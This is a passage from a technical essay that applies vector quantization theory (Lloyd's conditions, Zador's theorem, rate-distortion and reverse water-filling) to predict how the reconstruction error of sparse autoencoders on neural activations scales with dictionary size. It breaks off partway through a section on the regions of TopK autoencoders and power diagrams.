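# What vector quantization theory predicts about dictionary learning on neural activations

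## Quantizers, dictionaries and sparse autoencoders

Vector quantization, a technique from signal processing, replaces each point of a continuous data set with the nearest of a finite number of stored points. Sparse dictionary learning stores directions instead, and rebuilds each data point as a weighted sum of a few of them. Gray and Neuhoff (1998), in *Quantization*, date the theory of quantization to 1948. The theory includes exact laws for how fast the error shrinks as the number of stored points grows. Sparse dictionary learning, in the form of the sparse autoencoder, has become a common tool for examining the inside of neural networks, but the laws relating its error to dictionary size are mostly curves fitted to experiments.

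### Activation vectors

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer, the network holds a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector, whose length m is the ambient dimension. Image models also have activation vectors, usually one per image patch. These vectors carry a great deal of information about what the model is computing, but as raw numbers they are opaque to human readers (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

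Interpreting an activation vector one neuron at a time often fails. In the best-known example, which *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) revisits, a single neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a model in which an activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature on that input. A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, so with more than m features, some directions must overlap, and a readout along one of them picks up a little of the others. This interference is tolerable if few features are active at once. On this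 view, the useful units are directions rather than neurons, and researchers have to find them from the activation vectors alone.

Not everyone accepts the premise. Cammarata attributes the muddle in that early image model mostly to its architecture and to weak tools, and *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons in language models are sparse and can be described concisely. The dispute matters much more for interpreting a dictionary than for its reconstruction error, which anyone can measure whether or not the dictionary's directions match units that the network uses.

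### Vector quantizers and k-means

A vector quantizer has n stored points, the codewords $c_1, \dots, c_n$, which together form its codebook. A rule q assigns every vector x to one codeword, and the vectors that share a codeword make up its cell. Two quantities describe how well the quantizer does. The distortion is the mean squared error,

$$D = \mathbb{E}\,\|x - q(x)\|^2 .$$

Divided by the variance of the data, it equals 1 for a quantizer that always answers with the overall mean and 0 for a perfect one. The rate is the number of bits needed to say which codeword the rule chose, $\log_2 n$ if all labels have equal length, so a codebook of 1,024 points has a rate of 10 bits. (Gray and Neuhoff divide both quantities by the dimension of the vector, and they also treat codes with shorter labels for the more frequent codewords.)

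*Least Squares Quantization in PCM* (Lloyd, 1982), first presented in 1957, derives two conditions that a codebook of a given size must meet to minimize squared error. The derivation is for one-dimensional signals, but both conditions extend to vectors. First, each codeword must be the mean of its cell, because with the cells fixed, the mean minimizes the squared error within each cell. Second, each vector must be assigned to its nearest codeword, because with the codewords fixed, a vector's error is its squared distance to the codeword it is assigned to.

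The conditions also give a fitting procedure. It starts from any codebook, assigns each data point to its nearest codeword, moves each codeword to the mean of its assigned points, and repeats. Neither reassigning points nor moving codewords can raise the error. This is k-means clustering, where k is the number of codewords, written n from here on. Lloyd noted that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so the procedure can stop at a codebook that is only locally best. Gray and Neuhoff note that rerunning it from different starting points has proved effective against this.

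Lloyd also showed that an optimal quantizer has no empty cells if the data have more distinct values than there are codewords. If a cell were empty, using its codeword to split an occupied cell would reduce the error.

A bell curve with variance 1 is a good test case. With two codewords, the cells meet at zero, each codeword is the mean of its half of the curve (about −0.80 and 0.80), and the distortion is 0.363. Lloyd's distortions for 4, 8 and 16 codewords are 0.118, 0.035 and 0.0095. Each doubling divides the distortion by a slightly larger factor, rising from 3.1 to 3.6.

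### Intrinsic and ambient dimension

Quantization is harder in high dimensions than in one because a quantizer can need an exceedingly large number of codewords. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (Yang, Mandt and Theis, 2023) describes this poor scaling as the method's severe downside. But the relevant dimension is not always the number of components in the vector.

Take two perpendicular unit vectors u and v in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and let the data be the circle

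$$x(\theta) = u\cos\theta + v\sin\theta ,$$

with all angles equally likely. The ambient dimension m is 1,000. Yet one number, the angle, fixes the point completely, so the intrinsic dimension d is 1. (The circle lies in a plane, and a method that looks only for flat subspaces would therefore count two dimensions.) The best arrangement of n codewords cuts the circle into n equal arcs and puts a codeword at the mean of each, slightly inside the curve. A direct calculation gives

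$$D = 1 - \left(\frac{\sin(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}\right)^2 \approx \frac{\pi^2}{3n^2} .$$

The distortion is 0.0226 with 12 codewords and 0.0057 with 24. The formula does not depend on the dimension of the space, which is 1,000 here. If the data were spread evenly in all 1,000 directions, 24 codewords would remove almost none of the variance.

Shapes like this also occur in neural activations. Some concepts that a network represents are continuous or cyclic, such as the day of the week. A curved, low-dimensional set of activation vectors that encodes one such concept is called a feature manifold. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, lists several methods that model subspaces or manifolds because single directions seemed too narrow a unit.

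### Sparse dictionary learning

A dictionary is a set of n stored directions $w_1, \dots, w_n$, its atoms, usually of unit length. It approximates a vector as

$$x \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i w_i ,$$

where b is a constant offset and at most k of the coefficients $z_i$ differ from zero. The number k is the sparsity, and many papers write it L0. Learning the dictionary means choosing the atoms and, for every data point, the coefficients so that the mean squared error is as small as possible. For neural activations n is normally much larger than m, an excess that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats as essential: each vector needs only a few atoms, but different vectors need different ones.

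Like k-means, the classical algorithms alternate between two steps. They find good sparse coefficients with the atoms fixed, then use those coefficients to improve the atoms. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2014) points out that both steps are computationally demanding. A quantizer's assignment step searches through n codewords, but a dictionary of 100 atoms with k = 3 already has 161,700 possible subsets, each with its own best coefficients, so practical algorithms approximate the search. Two different sparse codes can also represent the same vector equally well, even when the dictionary is fixed (*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026), whereas a quantizer has such ties only on the boundaries between cells.

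### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with one cheap computation. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) describes it as an approximation to dictionary learning in which a single hidden layer computes the sparse code. The version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline has an encoder and a decoder:

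$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}} .$$

The encoder subtracts an offset, takes the inner product of the result with each of the n rows of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$, adds a bias, and applies a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Each of the n resulting units is a latent. The columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are the atoms, and the value of latent i is the coefficient of atom i in the reconstruction. Because the ReLU makes every coefficient zero or positive, a latent can never subtract its atom.

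Nothing so far makes the code sparse. The older remedy is an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the coefficients, times a constant λ, to the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i| .$$

Many small coefficients then become exactly zero, because keeping them would add more to the penalty than it would take off the reconstruction error. The penalty also shrinks the large ones. Gao and colleagues note that it pulls every positive activation toward zero, and a short calculation they leave out shows by how much. Suppose x, with the offset removed, is exactly a times one unit-length atom. The penalized loss is $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$. The reconstruction is too short by λ/2 even though the dictionary contains exactly the right direction. Part of an L1 autoencoder's error therefore comes from the penalty rather than from a shortage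 of atoms, which complicates comparison with a quantizer.

TopK, which Makhzani and Frey introduced on small images, avoids the problem. The encoder keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero, and the training loss is just the squared error. Gao and colleagues applied the method to language models. Their largest autoencoder had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. At equal sparsity, their TopK autoencoders reconstructed activations better than the ReLU baseline, and the gap widened as n grew. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe two other rules: JumpReLU, which learns activation thresholds, and BatchTopK, which limits the total number of active latents across a batch of inputs. For these, as for L1, k is an average over inputs and not a hard limit.

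Here n is the number of atoms in the dictionary, and k is the maximum number used to reconstruct one vector. Raising either tends to lower the error, but k has to stay small for the error to be meaningful. Reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches m, because m linearly independent atoms can reconstruct any m-dimensional vector. The informative experiment is therefore to fix k well below m and increase n.

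### The question

Vector quantization and dictionary learning both use a finite set of vectors to reduce squared error. *SplInterp* (2025) presents the sparse autoencoder as a generalization of k-means. For quantizers, Paul Zador proved in the 1960s that the optimal error falls as a fixed power of n, the number of vectors, in the limit of large n. Which quantization laws also hold for dictionaries?

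The circle shows that not all results from quantization theory carry over unchanged to sparse dictionaries. Four atoms, u, v and their negatives, reconstruct every point on it exactly with k = 2, while a quantizer with 24 codewords still has an error of 0.0057. At the other extreme, Gao and colleagues remark that an infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1 could reconstruct perfectly if its latents densely filled the space, but that the result would be unstructured and uninteresting. Such a dictionary would effectively be a codebook. Trained autoencoders fall between these extremes, and where they fall is partly an empirical question.

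Quantization theory suggests three predictions to test. First, at fixed k, error should fall as a power law, $n^{-s}$, where the width exponent s depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data and not on m. If the measured curve flattens out instead, the error that remains however large n becomes is the error floor. Second, an optimal quantizer uses every codeword, so a dead latent, one that has stopped activating on any data, would be a sign of faulty training and not of a dictionary that is too large. Capacity can also be wasted on tiling, where many atoms each respond to a small region of one manifold, perhaps at the expense of rare features elsewhere. Third, if the rate at which error falls with n is known, it implies a dictionary size beyond which further atoms reduce error too little to be worthwhile.

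The same letter often stands for different things in this literature, and k alone has three meanings in the works already cited. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), which is relevant to the circle example, introduces another letter. The symbols below keep the same meanings from here on.

| Symbol | Meaning | Usage elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| m | ambient dimension: length of the activation vector | d in Gao and colleagues and Lamsiyah and colleagues; N in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*; k in Gray and Neuhoff |
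| d | intrinsic dimension: independent directions in which the data vary locally | Shi and colleagues use d for the number of features |
| n | number of codewords or atoms, also called width | m in Lamsiyah and colleagues; K in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*; c in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*; k in Yang and colleagues |
| k | sparsity: atoms used for one vector | often L0 |
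| s | width exponent: error falls as $n^{-s}$ at fixed k | |
| α | the i-th most frequent feature has frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ | Gao and colleagues use α for a fitted constant |
| β | the loss on one feature that has $n_i$ atoms falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$ | Gao and colleagues use β, with subscripts, for fitted constants |

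## How quantization error falls as codewords are added

Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory sets a lower limit on the error of any code with a given number of bits, whatever the size of the codebook. W. R. Bennett's high-resolution theory gives the error of a quantizer whose cells are very small, and its results become exact only as the number of codewords n goes to infinity. For Gaussian data, the two theories agree on how fast the error eventually falls, but their error values differ by a constant factor.

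### Shannon's limit

The simplest case is a stream of independent Gaussian numbers with variance σ². With R bits per number, the lowest possible mean squared error is $\sigma^2 2^{-2R}$, so each extra bit per number divides it by four. This relation between bits and error is the rate-distortion function. Kipnis, Eldar and Goldsmith (2018), in *Analog-to-Digital Compression*, explain that only an encoder that handles long blocks of numbers jointly can approach this minimum. At high rates, a quantizer that rounds the numbers one at a time has 2.72 times the minimum error if all its labels have equal length, and 1.42 times if frequent values have shorter labels. Blocks help because a long list of independent Gaussian numbers almost always lies near the surface of a sphere, so a codebook needs no codewords elsewhere. Shannon drew the codewords independently from a suitable distribution, which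 gives a nearly optimal codebook for long blocks.

Now let the data be vectors with m independent Gaussian components of variance σ², and let R be the total number of bits for one vector. Each component then has R/m bits on average, and since $R = \log_2 n$, the error per dimension satisfies

$$\frac{D}{m} \;\ge\; \sigma^2\, 2^{-2R/m} = \sigma^2\, n^{-2/m} .$$

For 24 codewords in 1,000 dimensions, R is 4.6 bits and at least 99.4% of the variance remains as error. Reducing the error to half the variance would take 500 bits, or about $3 \times 10^{150}$ codewords.

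### Reverse water-filling

Data seldom have the same variance in every direction. For a Gaussian vector, rotating the axes to the principal directions leaves the squared error unchanged and makes the components independent, with variances $\sigma_1^2, \dots, \sigma_m^2$. The best division of bits among them depends on a single number τ, the water level:

$$R_i = \max\!\Big(0,\ \tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\tau}\Big), \qquad D_i = \min(\sigma_i^2, \tau) .$$

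A component whose variance exceeds τ receives enough bits to bring its error down to τ. A lower-variance component receives no bits, so the decoder fills in its mean and its whole variance counts as error. This rule is called reverse water-filling, and adding bits lowers τ.

With three components of variances 4, 1 and 0.25, the first bit goes entirely to the strongest component. The second component starts to receive bits after that, and the third once the total passes 3 bits. At 2 bits, the water level is 0.5, so the three components receive 1.5, 0.5 and 0 bits. The error is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25, or 24% of the total variance.

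The same pattern holds in general. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* (2024) notes that when the permitted error is high enough, only the components with the largest variance receive bits, and when it is low enough, every component has the same error. *Rate-Distortion Theory of Gaussian Mixtures via Posterior Label Sampling* (2026) states that the errors become equal once the average error per dimension falls to the smallest variance. Above that level, low-variance directions add to the error but don't affect the best choice of code.

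### Small cells

High-resolution theory starts from geometry. If the data are uniform on an interval of length 1, the best n codewords sit at the centers of n equal pieces, and the error is $1/(12n^2)$. In d dimensions, cut the unit cube into n smaller cubes. Each has volume 1/n, so its side is $n^{-1/d}$. The error along each of the d coordinates is the squared side divided by 12, which adds up to

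$$D = \frac{d}{12}\, n^{-2/d} .$$

The exponent comes from volume alone. Better cell shapes improve only the constant, and only slightly. In the plane, regular hexagons have about 4% less error than squares. A varying density is nearly constant within a small enough cell, so the same calculation applies to each cell. In *Asymptotically Optimal Block Quantization* (1979), Gersho used a heuristic argument to extend Bennett's one-dimensional formula to vectors, assuming many codewords and a small error.

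The exact result is Zador's theorem. Let X be a random vector in d dimensions, let p be the density of its distribution (strictly, of the part of the distribution that has a density), and let $D_n$ be the lowest distortion that n codewords can achieve. If $\mathbb{E}\,\|X\|^{2+\delta}$ is finite for some δ > 0, then

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} n^{2/d} D_n = Q_d \left( \int p(x)^{\frac{d}{d+2}}\, dx \right)^{\frac{d+2}{d}} .$$

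The constant $Q_d$ is the value of the limit for data spread uniformly over the unit cube. It is 1/12 on the line and $5/(18\sqrt3) \approx 0.160$ in the plane, where the cells are hexagons. In three dimensions it is conjectured to be 0.236, with truncated octahedra as cells (Boutoille and Pagès, 2026, *Zador Theorem for optimal quantization with respect to Bregman divergences*). Apart from their dimension, the data affect the limit only through the integral, assuming the codewords are placed optimally. The moment condition excludes distributions with tails so heavy that distant points would use up too much of the codebook. Bounded data always satisfy it.

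The theorem took decades to prove in full. Boutoille and Pagès recount that Zador's thesis of the 1960s essentially covered uniform distributions on the cube. James Bucklew and Gary Wise extended the result in 1982, but their proof was rigorous only for bounded data and had a gap in the unbounded case. Siegfried Graf and Harald Luschgy gave the first complete proof in 2000, closing the gap with Pierce's lemma, which bounds the error of the best codebook by a multiple of $n^{-2/d}$.

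For a bell curve with variance 1, the right-hand side is $\sqrt3\,\pi/2 \approx 2.72$, the same factor by which the distortion from rounding values one at a time exceeds Shannon's limit. Lloyd's distortions for 2, 4, 8 and 16 codewords, multiplied by n², are about 1.45, 1.9, 2.2 and 2.4, which approach 2.72 but are still below it at 16 codewords.

An optimal quantizer also has no error floor above zero. Pagès (2007), in *Quadratic optimal functional quantization of stochastic processes and numerical applications*, gives a proof that, for any distribution with finite variance, each added codeword strictly lowers the optimal error until it reaches zero, and that the error tends to zero as the number of codewords, n, grows. If a measured curve levels off above zero, either something other than the limits of the best codebook is causing the plateau, or n is too small to show the later decline.

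### Why intrinsic dimension sets the rate

If the data lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface inside an m-dimensional space, they have no density in that space, so the right-hand side of Zador's theorem in m dimensions is zero. The theorem still holds, but it implies only that the error falls faster than $n^{-2/m}$.

Applying the small-cell argument to the surface gives the correct rate. The cells have to cover only the surface, so if its d-dimensional volume is V, each cell has volume V/n and a width h of about $(V/n)^{1/d}$. Within one cell, the surface bends away from its tangent plane by a distance proportional to h². Bending therefore adds about h⁴ to the squared error, while the spread along the surface adds about h². Since the other m − d directions add almost nothing, the error falls as $n^{-2/d}$.

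According to Aydin and Iacobelli (2024), in *Asymptotic Quantization of Measures on Riemannian Manifolds via Covering Growth Estimates*, Peter Gruber and Benoît Kloeckner made this argument rigorous for bounded data on curved manifolds, and Mikaela Iacobelli extended the result to unbounded data. The formula is Zador's, with volume on the manifold in place of ordinary volume. Unbounded data require a stronger moment condition if the manifold expands quickly. On the hyperbolic plane, for example, there is a distribution with finite moments of every order for which $n^{2/d} D_n$ grows without limit.

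Those theorems measure distance along the manifold and keep the codewords on it, whereas k-means uses straight-line distance and places codewords wherever the cell means fall. Aydin (2025), in *Asymptotics of the Quantization Problem on Metric Measure Spaces*, covers the k-means case. The theorem applies to data on a countable union of smooth d-dimensional pieces (a rectifiable set, in technical terms) in ordinary space, with codewords allowed anywhere:

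$$\lim_{n\to\infty} n^{2/d} D_n = Q_d \left( \int \rho^{\frac{d}{d+2}}\, d\mathcal{H}^d \right)^{\frac{d+2}{d}} ,$$

where ρ is the density on the set and $\mathcal{H}^d$ measures d-dimensional volume. The ambient dimension m appears nowhere. Graf and Luschgy had conjectured that such a limit exists and is finite. Aydin proves the formula under one extra condition, roughly that parts of the data with very small probability also contribute very little error at this rate. Without that condition the conjecture can fail, even for bounded data.

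### The circle, exactly

The error formula for the unit circle, $D_n = 1 - (\sin x / x)^2$ with x = π/n, is exact at every n, which is rare for curved data. Rosenblatt and Roychowdhury (2018), in *Uniform distributions on curves and quantization*, prove that no codebook of n codewords has lower error than the one whose cells are n equal arcs. Each codeword is the mean of its cell and lies at distance sin x / x from the center. The error is therefore the mean squared length of the data minus that of the codewords. For large n, it is approximately $\pi^2/(3n^2)$, which equals $(2\pi)^2/(12n^2)$, the error on a straight segment as long as the circle's circumference.

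The table evaluates the formula over five doublings. The third column gives the width exponent $s$ over the latest doubling, and the fourth gives the dimension $d$ that $s$ would imply if $s = 2/d$ already held.

| Codewords n | Distortion | Exponent s over the last doubling | Implied dimension 2/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | | |
| 2 | 0.595 | 0.75 | 2.67 |
| 4 | 0.189 | 1.65 | 1.21 |
| 8 | 0.050 | 1.91 | 1.05 |
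| 16 | 0.013 | 1.98 | 1.01 |
| 32 | 0.0032 | 1.99 | 1.00 |

For a circle, eight codewords are enough to bring the implied dimension within 5% of its true value. But a circle is an easy case because it has one dimension, uniform density and constant curvature.

### The price of halving the error

If $D = C n^{-2/d}$, halving D requires multiplying n by $2^{d/2}$. Equivalently, Aydin and Iacobelli state that cutting the unsquared error by a factor of k takes $k^d$ times as many points. The last column of this table shows how much doubling the codebook reduces D.

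| Intrinsic dimension d | Factor in n that halves the error | Fall in error when n doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 75% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 4 | 29% |
| 10 | 32 | 13% |
| 20 | 1,024 | 6.7% |
| 50 | about 3 × 10⁷ | 2.7% |

The largest autoencoder trained by Gao and colleagues has 16 million latents. If each latent were a codeword, the rate would be 24 bits. By Shannon's limit, such a codebook would leave at least 3.6% of the variance unexplained for Gaussian data with equal variance in 10 independent directions, and at least 51% with 50 directions. Even a codebook this large would therefore reconstruct data poorly if they varied freely in many directions, however well it was trained.

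Poor training usually raises the error less than high dimension does. Codewords drawn at random from the data also give an error that falls as $n^{-2/d}$, with a larger constant. *Representation Gap* (Perera, Alves dos Santos and colleagues, 2026) derives this for points on a manifold as part of a theory of how neural networks generalize. A short calculation shows that, for uniform data and ignoring edges, random codewords have 6 times the optimal error in one dimension and about twice the optimal error in two.

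A bad construction can also change the exponent. The quantizer in *Random projection trees for vector quantization* (2008) repeatedly splits the data in two, choosing the splits partly at random. Each level of splits removes about 1/d of the remaining error. The resulting bound, $n^{-1/O(d)}$, does not depend on the ambient dimension, but it determines the exponent only up to a constant factor.

### Before the asymptotic law applies

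Zador's theorem does not specify how large n must be. Pierce's lemma holds at finite n, but its constant is unspecified, so it helps little with a particular data set. For Zador's theorem to be a good approximation, cells must be small compared with every relevant feature of the data: the distances over which the density changes, the radius of curvature, the gaps between separate parts of a manifold, and the spread in the direction where the data vary least.

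Weak directions can delay the law until the number of codewords is very large. Consider Gaussian data with 50 directions whose variances are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/50. By the water-filling formulas, the weakest direction receives no bits until the rate reaches 34 bits, or about 17 billion codewords. Until then, the slope of Shannon's limit keeps changing. Differentiating the formulas shows that the implied dimension, 2/s, equals D/τ throughout the curve. It starts at 4.5, is about 34 at 1,024 codewords, and reaches 50 only at 17 billion. A stretch of a log-log plot that looks straight can therefore give a dimension that is much too low. On the circle, small n gave a dimension that was too high.

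The dimension of the data can also depend on scale. Raginsky and Lazebnik (2005), in *Estimation of Intrinsic Dimensionality Using High-Rate Vector Quantization*, quantized a long thread wound around a doughnut-shaped surface. With about 100 codewords, the cells were wide enough to span neighboring turns of the thread, and the slope gave a dimension of 2.02. With nearly 700, the cells were small enough to follow the thread, and the slope gave 1.11. Each figure is correct at its own scale, so the exponent of a single power law fitted across both ranges would not describe the data at either scale.

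Data may also be a mixture of parts with different dimensions, as activation vectors would be if different concepts occupied different manifolds. The part with the highest dimension then sets the final rate at which error falls, because n codewords shared among all parts cannot represent that part better than n codewords devoted to it alone. The total error is therefore at least that part's optimal error with n codewords times its probability. *Pairwise Distortion Distribution with Graph-Based Importance Sampling* (Chen, Nuzman and Jalali, 2026) analyzes an equal mixture of a 2-dimensional and a 10-dimensional cube. The mixture's information dimension is 6, the average of the two, but a codebook's error eventually falls at the rate for dimension 10. At moderate n, much of the improvement may still come from the 2-dimensional half of the data.

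### Reading the dimension from the slope

If error falls as $n^{-2/d}$, the width exponent is s = 2/d, so the dimension is d = 2/s. Raginsky and Lazebnik used this relationship to estimate dimension. They trained k-means codebooks of many sizes on part of the data and measured the error on the rest. They then plotted log n against minus the log of the unsquared error and took the local slope as the dimension. For 20,000 samples from a "swiss roll", a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three dimensions, the estimate was 2.04 from held-out data and 1.88 from training data.

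The gap between those two numbers is systematic. As n approaches the number of training samples, each sample can have its own codeword and the training error drops to zero, whatever the dimension. Held-out error stops falling, because a codebook fitted to isolated samples doesn't improve on new ones. Raginsky and Lazebnik therefore estimate the dimension at the first minimum of the held-out slope, after the codebook has begun to follow the local structure and before there are too few samples per codeword.

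In high dimensions the memorization can be severe. *Regularized Residual Quantization* (Ferdowsi, Voloshynovskiy and Kostadinov, 2017) fitted 256 codewords to 1,000-dimensional data with decaying variances, for which the theoretical minimum distortion was 0.9185 of the variance. Ordinary k-means reached 0.67 on the training set, far below what is possible for the underlying distribution, and 1.005 on the test set, slightly worse than reconstructing every point as the mean. Random codewords with water-filled variances gave 0.94 on both sets. A scaling curve built from the k-means training errors would not have shown how error on new data changes as codewords are added.

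Even careful estimates of dimension disagree on real data. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image, Raginsky and Lazebnik estimated 7.1 for the digit 1 and 20.9 for the digit 2 from held-out error, and 6.5 and 16.0 from training error. Chen and colleagues estimated around 3 and 6 for the same two digits. Their method doesn't need a large codebook, because it estimates d from the fraction of sample pairs within distance r of each other, which shrinks in proportion to $r^d$ for d-dimensional data. All the estimates are higher for the 2s than for the 1s, but their sizes differ greatly between methods. By the $2^{d/2}$ rule, halving the error for the 2s would take 8 times as many codewords if d is 6, and about 1,400 times as many if d is 20.9.

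Noise is part of the problem. When Raginsky and Lazebnik added Gaussian noise to the swiss roll in every ambient direction, the dimension estimates rose with both the noise level and the number of ambient dimensions. They had fitted the noiseless curves with $a + b\,n^{-1/2}$ and found a small positive constant, a = 0.10, on held-out data, which they attribute to imperfect codebooks. The constant was larger when they added noise.

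The optimal error has no floor, but this constant looks like one because noise gives the data all m dimensions at small scales. Once the cells resolve the manifold, the remaining error is mostly noise variance, about σ² for each of the m − d directions off the manifold. Even when the cells become smaller than the noise, this part falls only as $n^{-2/m}$. With m = 1,000, no feasible codebook would reduce it noticeably. Over any range an experiment can cover, the curve is a power law plus a constant, and fitting a pure power law to it overestimates the dimension.

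## What changes when codewords become weighted sums of atoms

Unlike a codebook, a sparse dictionary multiplies each stored vector by a coefficient that varies with the input, then adds several of these products together. Making neither change, either one, or both gives four models, from k-means to sparse coding. Comparing them shows where each part of quantization theory stops applying.

### From k-means to sparse coding

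If a code may use only one atom, with its coefficient fixed at 1, and atoms may have any length, then the reconstruction is the atom itself. The dictionary is then a codebook, and learning it is the k-means problem. For this reason, Schnass (2014), in *Local Identification of Overcomplete Dictionaries*, describes vector quantization as an extreme case of dictionary learning. Autoencoders can come close to this case during training. Makhzani and Frey, keeping k = 15 latents active per image of a handwritten digit, found that in the first few epochs each latent could come to respond to its own group of training images, much as a codeword represents its own group of inputs.

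Now let the coefficient vary, and fix the length of every atom at 1. The best coefficient for a vector x on an atom w is the inner product ⟨x, w⟩, which leaves the error

$$\|x\|^2 - \langle x, w\rangle^2 = \|x\|^2 \sin^2\varphi ,$$

where φ is the angle between x and w. The atom now stands for every point along its direction. Signal processing calls this gain-shape quantization, because it separates a vector's length from its orientation. The version in *Dictionary Learning for Robotic Grasp Recognition and Detection* (2016) picks the atom with the largest inner product in absolute value, so each atom covers a whole line through the origin. In an autoencoder with non-negative coefficients, it covers only a ray.

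A free coefficient also changes which atoms are best. Schnass shows that with unit-length atoms and coefficients of +1 or −1, the best atom for a group of vectors points along their mean, once the vectors that use −1 have been flipped. With free coefficients, the best atom is the direction that captures the most squared length from the group (its leading singular vector), and long vectors have more influence on it.

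Using several atoms with fixed coefficients gives additive quantization. *Stacked Quantizers for Compositional Vector Compression* (2014) describes the usual form, which adds one codeword from each of several codebooks. Eight codebooks of 256 codewords store only 2,048 vectors, but these have $256^8$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, possible sums. The result is still a vector quantizer, so every lower bound on quantization error applies to it, with the number of sums in place of n. But its effective codewords can't move independently, and assigning vectors to them becomes hard. The squared error of a sum is

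$$\Big\|x - \sum_i w_i\Big\|^2 = \|x\|^2 - 2\sum_i \langle x, w_i\rangle + \sum_i \|w_i\|^2 + 2\sum_{i<j}\langle w_i, w_j\rangle .$$

The last term makes the best choice from one codebook depend on the choices from the others. It vanishes if the codebooks lie in perpendicular subspaces, as in product quantization, which *Approximate search with quantized sparse representations* (2016) calls especially efficient to learn and encode. *The Faiss library* (2024) states that without this restriction, there is no practical way to encode vectors optimally, let alone train the codebooks. Residual quantization is a greedy substitute that picks the codeword nearest to the vector, then the codeword nearest to what remains, and so on.

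When a codeword is a sum of several atoms with free coefficients, vector quantization becomes sparse coding. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) presented their dictionary learning algorithm, K-SVD, as a generalization of k-means. Like earlier methods, it alternates between updating the codes and updating the atoms, but it updates the atoms one at a time. To update an atom, it takes the data points that use it and subtracts the contributions of their other atoms. It then uses singular value decomposition to fit the remainders with one shared direction and a coefficient for each point. With one atom per point, the algorithm trains a gain-shape quantizer. If the coefficient must also equal 1, the best fit is the mean of the points assigned to the atom, and the algorithm is exactly k-means.

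In k-means, no step raises the error. Dictionary learning loses this guarantee because finding the best sparse code is NP-hard, and an approximate search can return a worse code than the one it replaces. Aharon and colleagues suggest restoring the guarantee by keeping the old choice of atoms whenever it was better, though they never needed to do this in their experiments.

### The circle and the ring

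The unit circle shows how much each change is worth. Let a dictionary have n evenly spaced unit atoms in the circle's plane, non-negative coefficients, and its offset at the center. A short calculation, not taken from these papers, gives the mean squared error with one active atom:

$$D = \frac12\left(1 - \frac{\sin 2x}{2x}\right), \qquad x = \frac{\pi}{n} .$$

For large n this approaches $\pi^2/(3n^2)$, the same as for codewords. The table compares the four models at n = 8.

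| Code | What 8 stored vectors can represent | Error on the circle |
|---|---|---|
| One codeword | 8 points | 0.0504 |
| One atom, free coefficient | 8 rays | 0.0498 |
| Two atoms, fixed coefficients | at most 28 points | at least 0.0042 |
| Two atoms, free coefficients | the whole plane | 0 |

A free coefficient on one atom hardly reduces the error, because it only rescales the atom and all the points have the same length. Combining two atoms with free coefficients can bring the error to zero for any n ≥ 3. With three atoms 120° apart, every point lies between two neighboring atoms and is a non-negative combination of them. The error therefore reaches zero at n = 3 instead of falling as a power of n.

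The error with one active atom depends on the position of the offset. If the offset were far outside the circle, eight rays would be nearly parallel, most could cross the circle twice, and the error would be only about 0.005. But then any vector without this feature would need an atom just to cancel the offset.

If the radius also varies uniformly between 0.5 and 1.5, the data form a ring. Codewords then have to cover a two-dimensional region, and Zador's theorem gives an error of about 0.91/n of the variance for n codewords. With rays, each point's squared error grows in proportion to its squared length, so the fraction of variance left over is the same as on the circle. For 100 rays that fraction is 0.00033, which would take about 2,800 codewords to match.

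The same reasoning applies in higher dimensions. If the data can vary freely in length as well as direction, the coefficient captures the length, and the width exponent for k = 1 is 2/(d − 1) instead of 2/d. Such variation is normal in the superposition model, where each feature direction is multiplied by the feature's strength. Curved manifolds are harder to analyze when more than one atom is active.

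### The cells of a TopK autoencoder

A quantizer has one cell for each codeword, while a TopK autoencoder has one region for each set of k latents that can be the k largest. Within a region, the reconstruction is an affine function of the input (a linear function plus a constant). *SplInterp* identifies exactly which arrangements of regions are possible.

The answer uses power diagrams, which generalize the nearest-codeword cells of a quantizer. Take n centers $\mu_i$ with weights $\alpha_i$, and define the power distance from x to center i as

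$$P_i(x) = \|x - \mu_i\|^2 - \alpha_i .$$

In an ordinary power diagram, each cell contains the points whose power distance to one center is smaller than to any other. With equal weights, these are the nearest-codeword cells. In a k-th order power diagram, each cell belongs to a set S of k centers and contains the points whose power distance to every center in S is smaller than to any center outside S. With n centers, there are $\binom{n}{k}$ such sets, though some cells may be empty.

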